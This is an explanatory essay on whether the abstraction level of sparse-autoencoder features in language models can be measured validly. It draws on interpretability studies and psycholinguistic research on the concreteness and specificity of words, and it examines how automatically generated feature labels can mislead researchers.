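# Is the abstraction level of a learned feature a valid measurable construct?

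## What is a learned feature, and what do people mean by calling one abstract?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers then update each list in turn by adding the results of their computations, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. Nobody designed them, and looking at them directly doesn't show what they mean.

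Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model's activations stand for, usually by studying features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as a name, a topic or a grammatical role. Researchers often rank features, calling some concrete, low-level or token-level and others abstract, high-level or conceptual. The ranking matters to safety work because a feature that stood for deception would be worth monitoring in a way that a feature for the word "lie" would not. Whether these terms refer to a single measurable property is an open question.

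### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A network's individual neurons are poor units to study because many respond strongly to several concepts with no visible connection between them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a feature more loosely, as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. Usually this structure is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list of activations; the further the activations lie along that pattern, the more active the feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), however, calls satisfying formal definitions elusive and notes that many researchers prefer the word "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings.

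A network seems to hold far more features than it has numbers to hold them in. According to the superposition hypothesis it manages this by using directions that lie almost at right angles to one another, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits that condition. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, and it has two parts. The encoder takes a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes how active each feature $i$ is:

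$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned pattern against which the encoder compares the activations, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original list by adding up the features' directions $\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$, each in proportion to its activation:

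$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first. Neither term measures meaning or abstraction, so any abstract features that appear are by-products of reconstructing activations with few active features.

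The best-known use of the method is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned, and dictionaries of different sizes contain different features. The smallest had one "San Francisco" feature, while the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each narrower than the original. A feature therefore depends on both the network and the dictionary, and a different dictionary might have divided the same activations into narrower features.

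### Labels and steering

The features in a dictionary come without names, so researchers collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. Templeton and colleagues compare the resulting automatic labels to variable names. To check some of their interpretations, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations scored high.

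That check shows that the concept is present when the feature is active. It was harder to show that the feature is active whenever the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept. Templeton and colleagues add that this gets harder the more abstract the feature is. The features that people most want to call abstract therefore have the least evidence for their labels.

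Steering tests how a feature affects a model's output. Researchers add, remove or fix the feature's activation while the model runs, then compare the output with the normal one. When the Anthropic team held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can control the output, but not what the feature represents. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) gives the example of a feature that makes a model backtrack in its reasoning, which might represent uncertainty or might just make the word "Wait" more likely.

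### Some terms from the theory of measurement

Psychologists' vocabulary for measurement is useful here. A construct is a property that people infer from several indicators instead of observing it directly. For example, a coach infers physical fitness from running times, resting pulse and push-ups. An operationalization is a concrete procedure that turns the construct into a number, such as timing a two-kilometre run. Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated, so a runner whose fitness hasn't changed should get about the same time on Tuesday and Thursday.

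Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If running speed and pulse recovery both measure fitness, people who run fast should also return to a normal pulse quickly after climbing stairs. Discriminant validity is a lack of agreement with measures of other constructs, so a running test that mostly tracked leg length would lack it. What was treated as one construct may also turn out to be several. Somebody who can do forty push-ups may run slowly, and a coach may then decide to score strength and endurance separately.

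*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies construct validity to tests of what models can do. Claims about models' internals need it at least as much. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the literature often calls features "semantically meaningful" without formal criteria for the phrase. The founding principle of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) is that before drawing any conclusion about a mechanism, researchers should ask how much of their interpretation depends on the way they measured. That question is worth asking when researchers call a feature "abstract".

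### What "highly abstract" meant in 2024

Templeton and colleagues list as a key result that the features in Claude 3 Sonnet are "highly abstract", which they explain as "multilingual, multimodal, and generalizing between concrete and abstract references". Elsewhere they say that the features both respond to and cause abstract behaviours. They call the features abstract on the basis of four kinds of fact.

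The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the same subject in different languages. The team gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every example, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Similarly, a feature for software backdoors activates on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

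A feature can respond to both instances of a concept and discussions of it. For example, a feature for security vulnerabilities is active on code that contains a vulnerability and on prose that discusses vulnerabilities in general.

The team has the most behavioural evidence for a feature that it interprets as errors in code. The feature activated on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about walking directions. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it doesn't respond only to typos. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model output an invented error message. When they set its activation far below zero on faulty code, the model output the result the code would have given without the bug.

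These observations are all solid, but they are about different things. The Golden Gate Bridge feature generalizes very well across languages and images, yet it refers to a single steel structure that anyone can visit. In their summary, Templeton and colleagues contrast features for famous entities and locations with "more abstract concepts like sarcasm or errors in code". The landmark feature is therefore an example of high abstraction in one place and belongs to the less abstract kind in another, though both uses of the word are sensible.

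Other passages use "abstract" in further ways. In a prompt about a man who wants to be alone, the team calls features for the words "be" and "alone" less abstract than features for sadness and for the need for solitude. The team chose to study the middle layer partly because it expected to find abstract features there. It also noticed that some Python features work on Java but not on Haskell, and conjectured that more abstract features are more likely to span many programming languages, though its only concrete example so far is the code-error feature. This conjecture assumes that "abstract" means something other than spanning many languages, since otherwise it would be true by definition.

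Templeton and colleagues shouldn't be faulted much for this, because they set out to show that SAEs work on a large model and never offered a measure of abstraction. Later work does offer measures, and each requires choosing a meaning of "abstract."

### Six senses of the word

The meaning of "abstract" closest to ordinary speech is low concreteness. A concept is concrete if the senses can perceive what it refers to. Psychologists have collected concreteness ratings for decades, in which "banana" scores high and "justice" low. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) relies on this meaning when it uses SAE features to predict brain responses that differ along an axis from concrete to abstract sentence meanings.

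Generality, the opposite of specificity, is how broad a category is. "Furniture" is more general than "rocking chair". The members of a more general category are not necessarily harder to perceive, since furniture is as visible as a rocking chair.

Surface invariance is a feature's tendency to keep its activation when wording, language or medium changes and meaning does not. The results on languages and images are examples of it. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a rubric to distinguish surface form from meaning. A language model is given ten strong activations of a feature and labels them as better explained by a surface rule or by a shared meaning. The feature counts as high-level only if one meaning fits at least six of the ten and no surface rule is a sufficient explanation on its own. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, a prominent example of surface invariance from Anthropic, would probably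 fail because the rubric lists named entities among the surface rules, alongside punctuation and markup.

Contextual reach is how widely the text that influences a feature's activation is spread. Lin and colleagues measure it with feature nonlocality (FNL), the entropy, in bits, of the distribution of influence on the feature across earlier positions. FNL is zero when a single position has all the influence. With their usual window of 128 tokens, the maximum is seven bits, reached when every position has equal influence.

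Cross-context alignment comes from neuroscience. Suppose a network sees squares and circles, some red and some blue. Subtracting its average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction that encodes shape among red things, and the same subtraction for blue things gives a second direction. If the two directions are parallel, the network encodes shape in the same way whatever the colour, and neuroscientists call that format abstract. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) adopts this usage and defines abstraction as the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. Under mild assumptions, a classifier that learned shape from red examples makes fewer mistakes on blue ones as the similarity rises.

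The last sense of "abstract" is late position in the network, which is more a proxy than a meaning. In 2014, as Barez and colleagues recount, the computer scientists Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that early layers of an image network detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Many researchers expect a similar progression in language models, and the evidence partly supports them. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Lin and colleagues found that contextual reach rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), which uses measures of cross-context alignment, finds that the geometry changes over a session mainly in higher layers. Depth may track one sense of abstraction up to the middle of a network and another beyond it.

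### Six features in three orders

The table shows how much the choice of sense matters. It uses three of the senses to rank features for the name Robert, beagles, animals, the colour red, justice, and the writer's uncertainty, with 1 as the least abstract.

| Feature | Low concreteness (reasoned) | Generality (reasoned) | Contextual reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robert" | 2 | 1 | 0.98 bits (measured) |
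| beagle | 1 | 2 | low, if the word triggers it (reasoned) |
| animal | 3 | 3 | low, if the word triggers it (reasoned) |
| red | 4 | 6 | low, if the word triggers it (reasoned) |
| justice | 6 | 4 | low, if the word triggers it (reasoned) |
| the writer is uncertain | 5 | 5 | 5.09 bits (measured) |

The concreteness column is based on simple reflection. People can see, hear and smell a beagle. They can do the same with a man called Robert, though the name alone doesn't identify which man. Animals are perceptible but don't all look alike, and red is visible but isn't a physical object. Uncertainty can show in a voice or a face, but justice can't. The order of positions 2 to 4 is debatable, but it is hard to imagine an argument for placing justice among them.

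Generality is harder to rank by, because "beagle" and "animal" are the only nested pair in the list, since every beagle is an animal. The other concepts are placed by how many kinds of thing they apply to. "Robert" applies to a group of people, "beagle" to one breed and "animal" to one kingdom of living things. Justice can be a quality of acts, laws and institutions, a writer can be uncertain about any subject, and anything visible can be red.

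The table contains only two measurements, both in the column for contextual reach. They are medians that Lin and colleagues report for two features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The other entries depend on what one assumes activates each feature. If a justice feature is active on the word "justice", it needs little more context than the Robert feature does, and it drops from the most abstract place in the table to near the least abstract. If it is active on a fair verdict in a story that doesn't use the word, it stays near the most abstract end. Lin and colleagues make the same point about "beauty", which could label a feature for the word or a feature for a described scene. In their data, four features with nearly interchangeable labels about uncertainty or possibility had medians of 1.44, 3.20, 3.36 and 5.09 bits, so even the measured entry at the bottom of the table depends on which of the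 four one picks.

So justice is more abstract than red by concreteness but less abstract by generality, and the two may not differ in contextual reach. Yet "Robert" is low and uncertainty is high in every column, so a researcher who compared only those two would conclude that the senses agree. Lin and colleagues illustrate their "concrete-to-abstract continuum" with seven features that run from "Robert" to uncertainty. The illustration is persuasive, but their comparison of FNL with two other tests on roughly a hundred features is better evidence.

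### One property, several, or a relation?

Everything in the table is compatible with abstraction being a single property. A construct only requires that its indicators have a common source, and they can still disagree about particular cases, as indicators of fitness do about particular people. One plausible source is that as successive layers combine information from more of the text, they may discard details of wording and keep what helps prediction. Contextual reach, surface invariance and depth would then rise together. Lin and colleagues argue along these lines, presenting FNL as an axis of abstraction level because features with high FNL are harder to activate by inserting a few words and somewhat more likely to stay active when the text is paraphrased. The correlations are moderate at best, and they describe FNL as a correlational witness. Low concreteness fits this explanation worst,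 since it is not obvious why being able to see or touch a thing should affect how many earlier words a feature depends on.

The rival view is that "abstract" covers several properties, much as "big" does for companies. A company can be big in revenue, staff or market value, and the confusion ends once the speaker says which. On this view, researchers can easily fix the problem by naming the sense they mean and reporting the number for it. But proponents still have to explain why the measures correlate at all, and a safety team facing a dictionary of several million features would not get the single scale it would like to have.

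A different answer again is that abstraction is no property of a feature in the first place, but a relation between a feature, a task and a set of contexts. The score that Yang and colleagues use has this character. Nobody can compute it for shape alone; one must say across what, such as colour. Their mathematics gives the point more force. In the simplest network that they analyse, training drives abstraction towards

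$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ describes the inputs and $\nu_y$ the answers that the network has to learn. Each is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape on its own. If either is zero, abstraction ends up perfect. If both are large, it ends up poor, in the very same architecture.

The code-error feature supports the relational answer. Changing the input from Python to C doesn't affect it, but changing from code to prose does, so whether it is abstract depends on which change we consider. However, a property that varies with context may still be measurable. A person's temper varies with the situation, yet psychologists get useful scores by averaging over many situations. Lin and colleagues report that in Gemma-2-2B, the ranking of features by FNL stays largely the same when the text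 changes from encyclopedia articles to mathematics problems or Python code. We would have no reason to expect this if abstraction were merely a relation to context.

These answers lead to different predictions. If abstraction is one property, its measures should agree on an ordinary sample of features, including ones like "red" and "justice". If it is several properties, measures of the same property should agree with each other but not with measures of the others. If it is a relation, a single measure should rank the same features differently when the researcher changes the task or the contexts.

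## What happened when psychologists measured the abstractness of words?

"Abstract" has several meanings in psychology too, and psychologists have quantified two of them by measuring the concreteness and specificity of words. Words should be easier to measure than features, because any speaker can give an opinion on a word and lexicographers have already sorted tens of thousands of nouns into categories. If the two measures turned out to be interchangeable, that would give some support to the idea that abstraction is a single property.

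### How people rate concreteness

Psychologists usually measure a word's concreteness by asking people to rate it. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman collected such ratings in early 2013 for *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. They recruited US residents through an online marketplace and asked them to rate lists of 300 words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), or say that they didn't know a word well enough. According to the instructions, a concrete word refers to something people can experience directly through their senses or actions, so the easiest way to explain it is to point or demonstrate. You can explain "sweet" by giving somebody sugar, and "jump" by jumping. An abstract word such as "justice" has to be explained with other words.

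Each list began with ten words from across the range, including "shirt", "marriage" and "infinity", to familiarize people with the scale. Every list also included the same 29 control words, which helped the team detect careless raters. If someone's ratings of these words barely correlated with older ratings, the team discarded all of that person's ratings for the list. Most words ended up with at least 25 ratings. The team then dropped every word that more than 15 percent of raters didn't know, which left averages for 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions.

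These averages are highly repeatable. For the 3,935 words that also appear in an older database, the old and new ratings have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The study discarded raters who departed from the older ratings, which raises the correlation a little, but this filter was much too lenient to produce such a high figure.

The agreement is closer than it should be, because the team had written new instructions to correct the older ratings' heavy reliance on sight. The instructions asked raters to consider every sense as well as their own actions, but the raters seem to have mostly ignored this. "Deafening" averaged 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, near the abstract end of the scale, although both words describe direct sensory experiences. On a separate scale for how strongly people experience something by hearing, they scored 5.00 and 4.95. Brysbaert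 and colleagues conclude that raters apparently cannot consider several senses at once. Concreteness ratings are reliable, but they measure something closer to whether people can see or touch a thing than to the definition the raters had been given.

### How to compute specificity from a taxonomy

Specificity is a relation between categories, since "dog" is specific compared with "animal" but general compared with "beagle". Researchers have mostly measured it using a taxonomy instead of asking people. The standard choice is WordNet, an electronic dictionary from Princeton University that links each sense of a noun to a broader category. "Dog" comes under "mammal", for example, and every chain of broader categories ends at "entity".

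Iliev and Axelrod (2017), in *The Paradox of Abstraction*, proposed two ways of reading specificity off such a tree. One is depth, the number of steps between a concept and the root. The other depends on how many narrower concepts lie below it. For a concept with $n$ descendants in a tree of $N$ nodes, it is

$$-\log_2 \frac{n+1}{N}$$

In a tree of eight nodes, a concept at the end of a branch has no descendants and scores $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits, because narrowing eight possibilities to one takes three halvings. A concept with two descendants scores $-\log_2(3/8)$, or about 1.4 bits. The root has seven descendants and scores 0, because learning that the right node is at or under the root rules nothing out.

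The two measures can give different results. A leaf directly below the root and a leaf four steps down both score 3 bits, though the second is much deeper. Both measures also depend on choices made by the people who built the tree, and some of those choices were odd. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, note that the first sense of "tablespoon" in WordNet is the amount that a tablespoon holds, so a program that looks up the first sense will place the word under "abstraction". The first sense of "letter" sits under both "physical entity" and "abstraction", because a letter is both a document and a text.

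### Concreteness and specificity in 13,518 nouns

Bolognesi and colleagues compared the two properties across 13,518 nouns, taking concreteness from the 2013 ratings and computing specificity from WordNet in three ways. The simplest uses only depth, $d$, and equals $(1 + d)/20$, because the tree is at most 20 levels deep. The other two combine depth with the number of descendants, $n$. They differ in $N$, which counts either all 82,115 noun nodes or only those on the same side of WordNet's divide between physical entities and abstractions. The published formula for these two adds $\log((1+n)/N)$ to the depth instead of subtracting it, which would make a category more specific the more subcategories it has. This may be a misprint, and it doesn't affect the depth-only version.

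| Version of specificity | Correlation with concreteness (Pearson) | Correlation of ranks (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and descendants, all nouns | 0.263 | 0.272 |
| Depth and descendants, same side of the divide | 0.267 | 0.295 |
| Depth only | 0.354 | 0.361 |

More concrete nouns tend to be more specific, but the tendency is weak. Even at the highest correlation between the two in the table, the ranking by one property accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the ranking by the other. The three versions of specificity correlate with each other at between 0.82 and 0.99, but some of that agreement is to be expected, because all three use depth in the same taxonomy and share its quirks.

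Crossing the two properties gives four groups of nouns.

| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstract** | idea, belief, destiny, absurdity | monotheism, fundamentalism, summons, bootleg |
| **Concrete** | forest, cloth, seafood, ashes | aspirin, heifer, antelope, scalpel |

People's usual examples of abstract and concrete concepts come from the top left and the bottom right, which may be why the two properties are easy to confuse. The general concrete nouns include many mass nouns, such as "cloth", that refer to things without clear boundaries.

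Few nouns are both specific and abstract. With both properties on a scale from 1 to 5, 599 nouns score below 2 on both, but only ten have a specificity above 3 and a concreteness below 3. Bolognesi and colleagues suggest that such words name parts of social reality, such as religions and court orders, which exist because people recognize them. Ten words are not much evidence for this, and one of them, "general", probably doesn't belong in the group. Its specificity score is based on WordNet's first sense for the noun, the army officer, while the people who rated its concreteness saw the word on its own and were probably thinking of the adjective.

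Either abstract categories really have fewer levels, or lexicographers have divided them less finely. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, shows that at least some abstract categories have many levels. For example, religion is a kind of belief, and it contains the successively narrower categories of monotheism, Christianity, Protestantism and Calvinism, each with its own word.

### Asking people about specificity as well

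A taxonomy might not reflect how ordinary speakers divide up the world, so Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024), in *Specificity ratings for English data*, asked 531 native speakers to judge specificity. The participants saw four words at a time and picked the most specific and the most general. This method, called best–worst scaling, suits specificity because every answer is a comparison. Each group of four words received at least ten answers, which the team used to score about a thousand words from a list that other researchers had compiled to study emotion. To check reliability, the team repeatedly split the answers in half at random and computed scores from each half. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95.

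The new specificity scores correlate at 0.54 with WordNet's depth measure, across 669 nouns, and at 0.55 with concreteness, across the whole list. Ravelli and colleagues treat each correlation as a sign that the two measures are related but distinct. That is reasonable for each correlation alone, but the two together are more troubling, because the two measures of specificity agree no better with each other than the new scores agree with concreteness, the property researchers want to distinguish from specificity. The comparison is rough because the sets of words differ, but the two specificity measures should agree much more closely than this to show convergent validity.

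One possible reason is that the two ratings share a method. In both cases people judge words without any context, and someone who thinks of a vivid example may rate the word as both concrete and specific. Another is that WordNet is a noisy measure of specificity, which would weaken its correlation with other measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave "radiator" a specificity of 0.96, while its depth in WordNet gives 0.13. "Crown" and "rainbow" have similar gaps. Such a low score for "radiator" seems implausible, so some of the disagreement surely comes from errors in WordNet's measure. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure each property by several methods, a design known as multitrait-multimethod analysis.

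### Opposite effects on speed

Concreteness and specificity also have different effects on how quickly people recognize words. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. Iliev and Axelrod analyzed response times for 40,481 English words, controlling for word length and frequency, as Lamarra, Villani and Bolognesi (2025) recount in *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task*. People recognized concrete words faster than abstract ones, but specific words more slowly than general ones. If concreteness and specificity were two measures of one property, they should have affected response times in the same direction.

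Ravelli and colleagues tested this with their human ratings of specificity and five sets of lexical decision times. In four of the five, people again took longer to respond to specific words, with a gap of 21 to 69 milliseconds between the most general word and the most specific. But specific words also tend to be rarer and less familiar. When the team added frequency, familiarity, the age at which people learn a word and several other variables to the analysis of three of these sets, specificity remained significant in only one. In that set, specificity explained 0.4 percent of the variation in response times beyond what the other variables explained, and concreteness explained 0.3 percent.

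The effect of specificity reversed in a semantic decision task, where people have to think about a word's meaning to decide whether it refers to something concrete or abstract. People responded about 159 milliseconds faster to the most specific words than to the most general ones, or 104 milliseconds faster with the other variables included. Ravelli and colleagues suggest that people think of an example before they answer, and that "aspirin" brings one to mind at once while "substance" could bring up many.

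Lamarra and colleagues then ran both tasks with 120 Italian words chosen for the purpose, 30 for each combination of concrete or abstract with specific or general. They kept the four groups similar in length and frequency. "Dromedary" was specific and concrete, for example, and "disquiet" was general and abstract. With 43 students, neither property had a significant effect on lexical decisions, though concreteness came close. With 44 students, semantic decisions were faster for more concrete and more specific words, by about 65 milliseconds for each point of concreteness on a five-point scale and 48 for each point of specificity. The team found no evidence that either effect depended on the other.

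This is the best evidence that concreteness and specificity are separate properties, though it has weaknesses. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.29, but the researchers had picked words that varied in one property without the other, so we can't infer much from it about words in general. The raters also saw less difference in specificity among abstract words than the researchers intended. On average, they rated specific concrete words 1.9 points above general concrete ones for specificity, but the gap among abstract words was only 0.5 points. When Ravelli and colleagues analyzed the abstract words in their English data separately, specificity had no significant effect on semantic decisions. Perhaps people can order animals and tools by specificity but have only a vague sense of how to order feelings and ideas.

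Many psychologists have decided to use separate words for the two properties. Bolognesi describes a glossary of terms for research on meaning in which 54 authors gave abstraction and abstractness separate entries. Abstraction is the process of forming general ideas by finding what experiences, words or other concepts have in common. Abstractness is the opposite of concreteness. All 54 endorsed the definition of abstraction, even though the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had once assigned the term six senses.

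### What an average rating can hide

Even as a measure of one property, concreteness ratings have drawn much criticism. Pollock (2018) pointed out that people agree about words at the ends of the scale but not about those in the middle. If 24 people rate a word and the average is 3, all of them may have chosen 3, or half may have chosen 1 and half 5. In the second case nobody thinks the word is moderately concrete, but its average is the same. Examples of such words include "game", which can be a physical activity or a strategy, and "side", which can be a surface or an aspect of a problem. An experimenter who picks words from the middle of the scale to represent medium abstractness may end up with ambiguous words instead.

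In *What Are Abstract Concepts?*, the philosopher Guido Löhr (2021) gives a reason for these disagreements. He argues that raters judge strings of letters, whereas psychologists want to know about concepts. "Chair" can mean a piece of furniture or the head of a committee, and a rater who sees only the word has to guess which is meant or average the two. When researchers put a word into a sentence, as in "a field of flowers" or "a field of research", raters agree much more, and they rate the literal use as concrete and the metaphorical one as abstract. But few words have ratings of this kind so far.

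Löhr also objects that raters apply the wrong criterion, which better instructions can't fix so easily. Psychologists usually study abstract concepts to find out whether the mind represents some concepts by means other than perception and movement. Whether something is a physical object is a poor guide to that. For example, atoms are physical, and people rate "atom" as fairly concrete, at 481 on an older scale from 100 to 700. But nobody could learn what an atom is just by having someone point at one.

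Löhr's later paper, *Does the mind care about whether a word is abstract or concrete?* (2023), goes further and argues that there is surprisingly little reason to believe that concreteness explains why people process certain words faster. Psychologists often assume that it does, treating concreteness as a natural kind like gold, whose shared atomic structure explains its density, its melting point and much else. But people might process concrete words faster because of other properties that usually go along with concreteness. Lamarra and colleagues describe two studies that support this suspicion. Both compared concrete and abstract words that were equally easy to picture and to think of a context for, and in both, people recognized the abstract words faster.

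One explanation for that result was that abstract words carry more emotion. When researchers use concreteness ratings, abstract concepts can appear more emotional. But when the linguist Bodo Winter measured the difference between concrete and abstract without those ratings, he found that concrete concepts were more emotional. A theory about how people understand abstract concepts had therefore depended partly on how psychologists decided which concepts were abstract.

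Langland-Hassan and Davis doubt that a concept has a fixed degree of abstractness. They propose a measure called trial concreteness, which applies to a single task. In their experiments, people see a target picture and choose the most closely related item from several others. The trial is concrete if the right answer looks more like the target, or occurs with it more often, than the other options do. It is abstract if one of the wrong answers does so instead. Pairing a candle with a desk lamp is easy if the alternatives are a shoe and a banana, but it takes some abstraction if one of them is a stick of white chalk. The concept of a light source is the same in both trials. Trial concreteness therefore gives a way to quantify the relational view of abstraction from the previous section.

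### The defence of ratings

Psychologists still use concreteness ratings constantly, for some good reasons. The ratings are cheap to collect, cover most of the common vocabulary and hardly change when new people provide them. Specificity scores are also fairly consistent between languages. Ravelli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between English and Italian scores for translation pairs. They attribute some of the largest gaps to culture, but ambiguity explains at least one. "Rabies" scores 0.84 in English, while its translation "rabbia" scores only 0.35 in Italian, where it is also the ordinary word for anger.

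The ratings also predict behaviour. Across many tasks, people recognize and remember concrete words better than abstract ones. In the English semantic decisions, concreteness uniquely explained 3.6 percent of the variation in response times, more than any other variable did. But the task was to judge whether words were concrete, so we would expect concreteness ratings to help.

The critics and defenders are partly concerned with different uses of the ratings. A rating can be useful for choosing words for an experiment without revealing anything fundamental about the mind. That use only requires "banana" and "belief" to be rated far apart every time, and they are. The criticisms are more serious for anyone who explains a result by saying that a word is abstract, or who relies on small differences in the middle of the scale.

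### From words to features

The same distinction between sorting and explaining applies to features in a neural network, but the measures are harder to transfer. People can't rate how concrete a direction in a network's activations is. They could rate the feature's automatically generated label, but then they would be rating words again, with the ambiguity Löhr describes, and the label might describe the feature poorly.

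Best–worst scaling is more promising. A judge could read texts that activate four different features and pick the feature whose texts share the broadest theme. The judge wouldn't need the features' labels and wouldn't have to be human. Bolognesi reports that language models using this method approximate people's specificity ratings fairly well, though performance varies between models and tasks. But the judge would be rating the theme of the texts, and the feature might be responding to something else in them.

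Specificity from a taxonomy has a different problem. Everyone who uses WordNet uses the same tree, but features have no agreed taxonomy, and any hierarchy among learned features would depend on the dictionary they came from. Suppose a San Francisco feature has no narrower features below it in a dictionary of one million features. Iliev and Axelrod's formula gives it 19.9 bits. If a dictionary of 34 million contains the same feature with ten narrower ones below it, the formula gives 21.6 bits. The feature would count as more specific, even though it responds to exactly the same texts and now has subcategories. These scores would lack measurement invariance, because the same number would mean different things in different dictionaries.

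The features of language models might reflect specificity more than concreteness, though this is a conjecture. A model trained only on text has no senses, so whether people can touch a thing affects it only through what they write. Specificity may leave clearer traces in the contexts from which models learn. According to research that Bolognesi summarizes, specific nouns in English and Italian appear in a narrower range of contexts than general nouns, whether or not they are concrete. Models that also train on images might differ.

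The methods psychologists used to check their measures of words apply to features more easily than the measures themselves do. Pollock's complaint about averages applies directly to contextual reach. A feature with a medium score might always depend on a few sentences, or it might sometimes respond to a single word and sometimes to a whole page. Researchers can find out which by reporting the spread of each feature's scores along with the median. They can also control for frequency, as the studies of response times did. In the English ratings, specificity had a correlation of −0.48 with word frequency, and much of its apparent effect on lexical decisions disappeared once the analysis included frequency and familiarity. Some features are active on far more tokens than others, so a measure of their abstraction could mostly reflect how common they are.

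## Do a feature's label and its layer show how abstract it is?

Nobody has rated the concreteness of features, but Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts millions of features from open models, shows each feature's automatically generated label and the layer it comes from. Both seem to indicate how abstract the feature is. A label such as "lasting, enduring, eternal states" sounds abstract, and many researchers expect later layers to hold more abstract features than early ones.

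### How a feature for one word gets an abstract label

The feature with that label comes from Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the texts that activate this feature most, the most active token was always "forever". Another feature had the label "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but its most active token was always "lively", whether the text was about a debate, a piece of music or a place.

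This error is easy to make because the language model that writes the labels is given a small set of texts in which the feature is active, and all the texts containing "forever" mention something that lasts. So "the word 'forever'" and "eternal states" fit the evidence equally well. Testing the feature on texts about permanence that don't contain the word would show which label is right, but the standard procedure gives the model only texts that activate the feature.

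Every word also belongs to several broader categories, and the labeller may pick an irrelevant one. A feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but GPT-5 labelled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs". In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a text to fit this label, about an analyst who checks some figures and signs a report. The feature's activation on that text was zero. On a list of invented film titles containing "Hates", the activation was 12.4, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia.

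Labels can also make a feature seem less abstract than it is. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that diagnoses bad labels and distinguishes two ways a labeller can fail. In "missed syntax", the label omits a surface pattern that the texts share, such as a prefix. In "missed context", it omits a shared topic or tone. Because labels can err in either direction, researchers can't correct for the errors by treating every feature as slightly less abstract than its label.

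Better instructions may help, though they can't supply the missing counterexamples. For example, the prompt in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) tells the labeller to point out when a feature always activates on the same token. *SAGE* (2025) addresses the lack of counterexamples more directly by having a language model propose several explanations, test them on the network, and revise them based on the results.

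### How well labels predict activation

Researchers have several ways to score a label. In the original method, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Many researchers now use two tests that require less computation. In detection, a judge reads the label and picks out the texts that activate the feature from a mixed set. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens the feature responds to.

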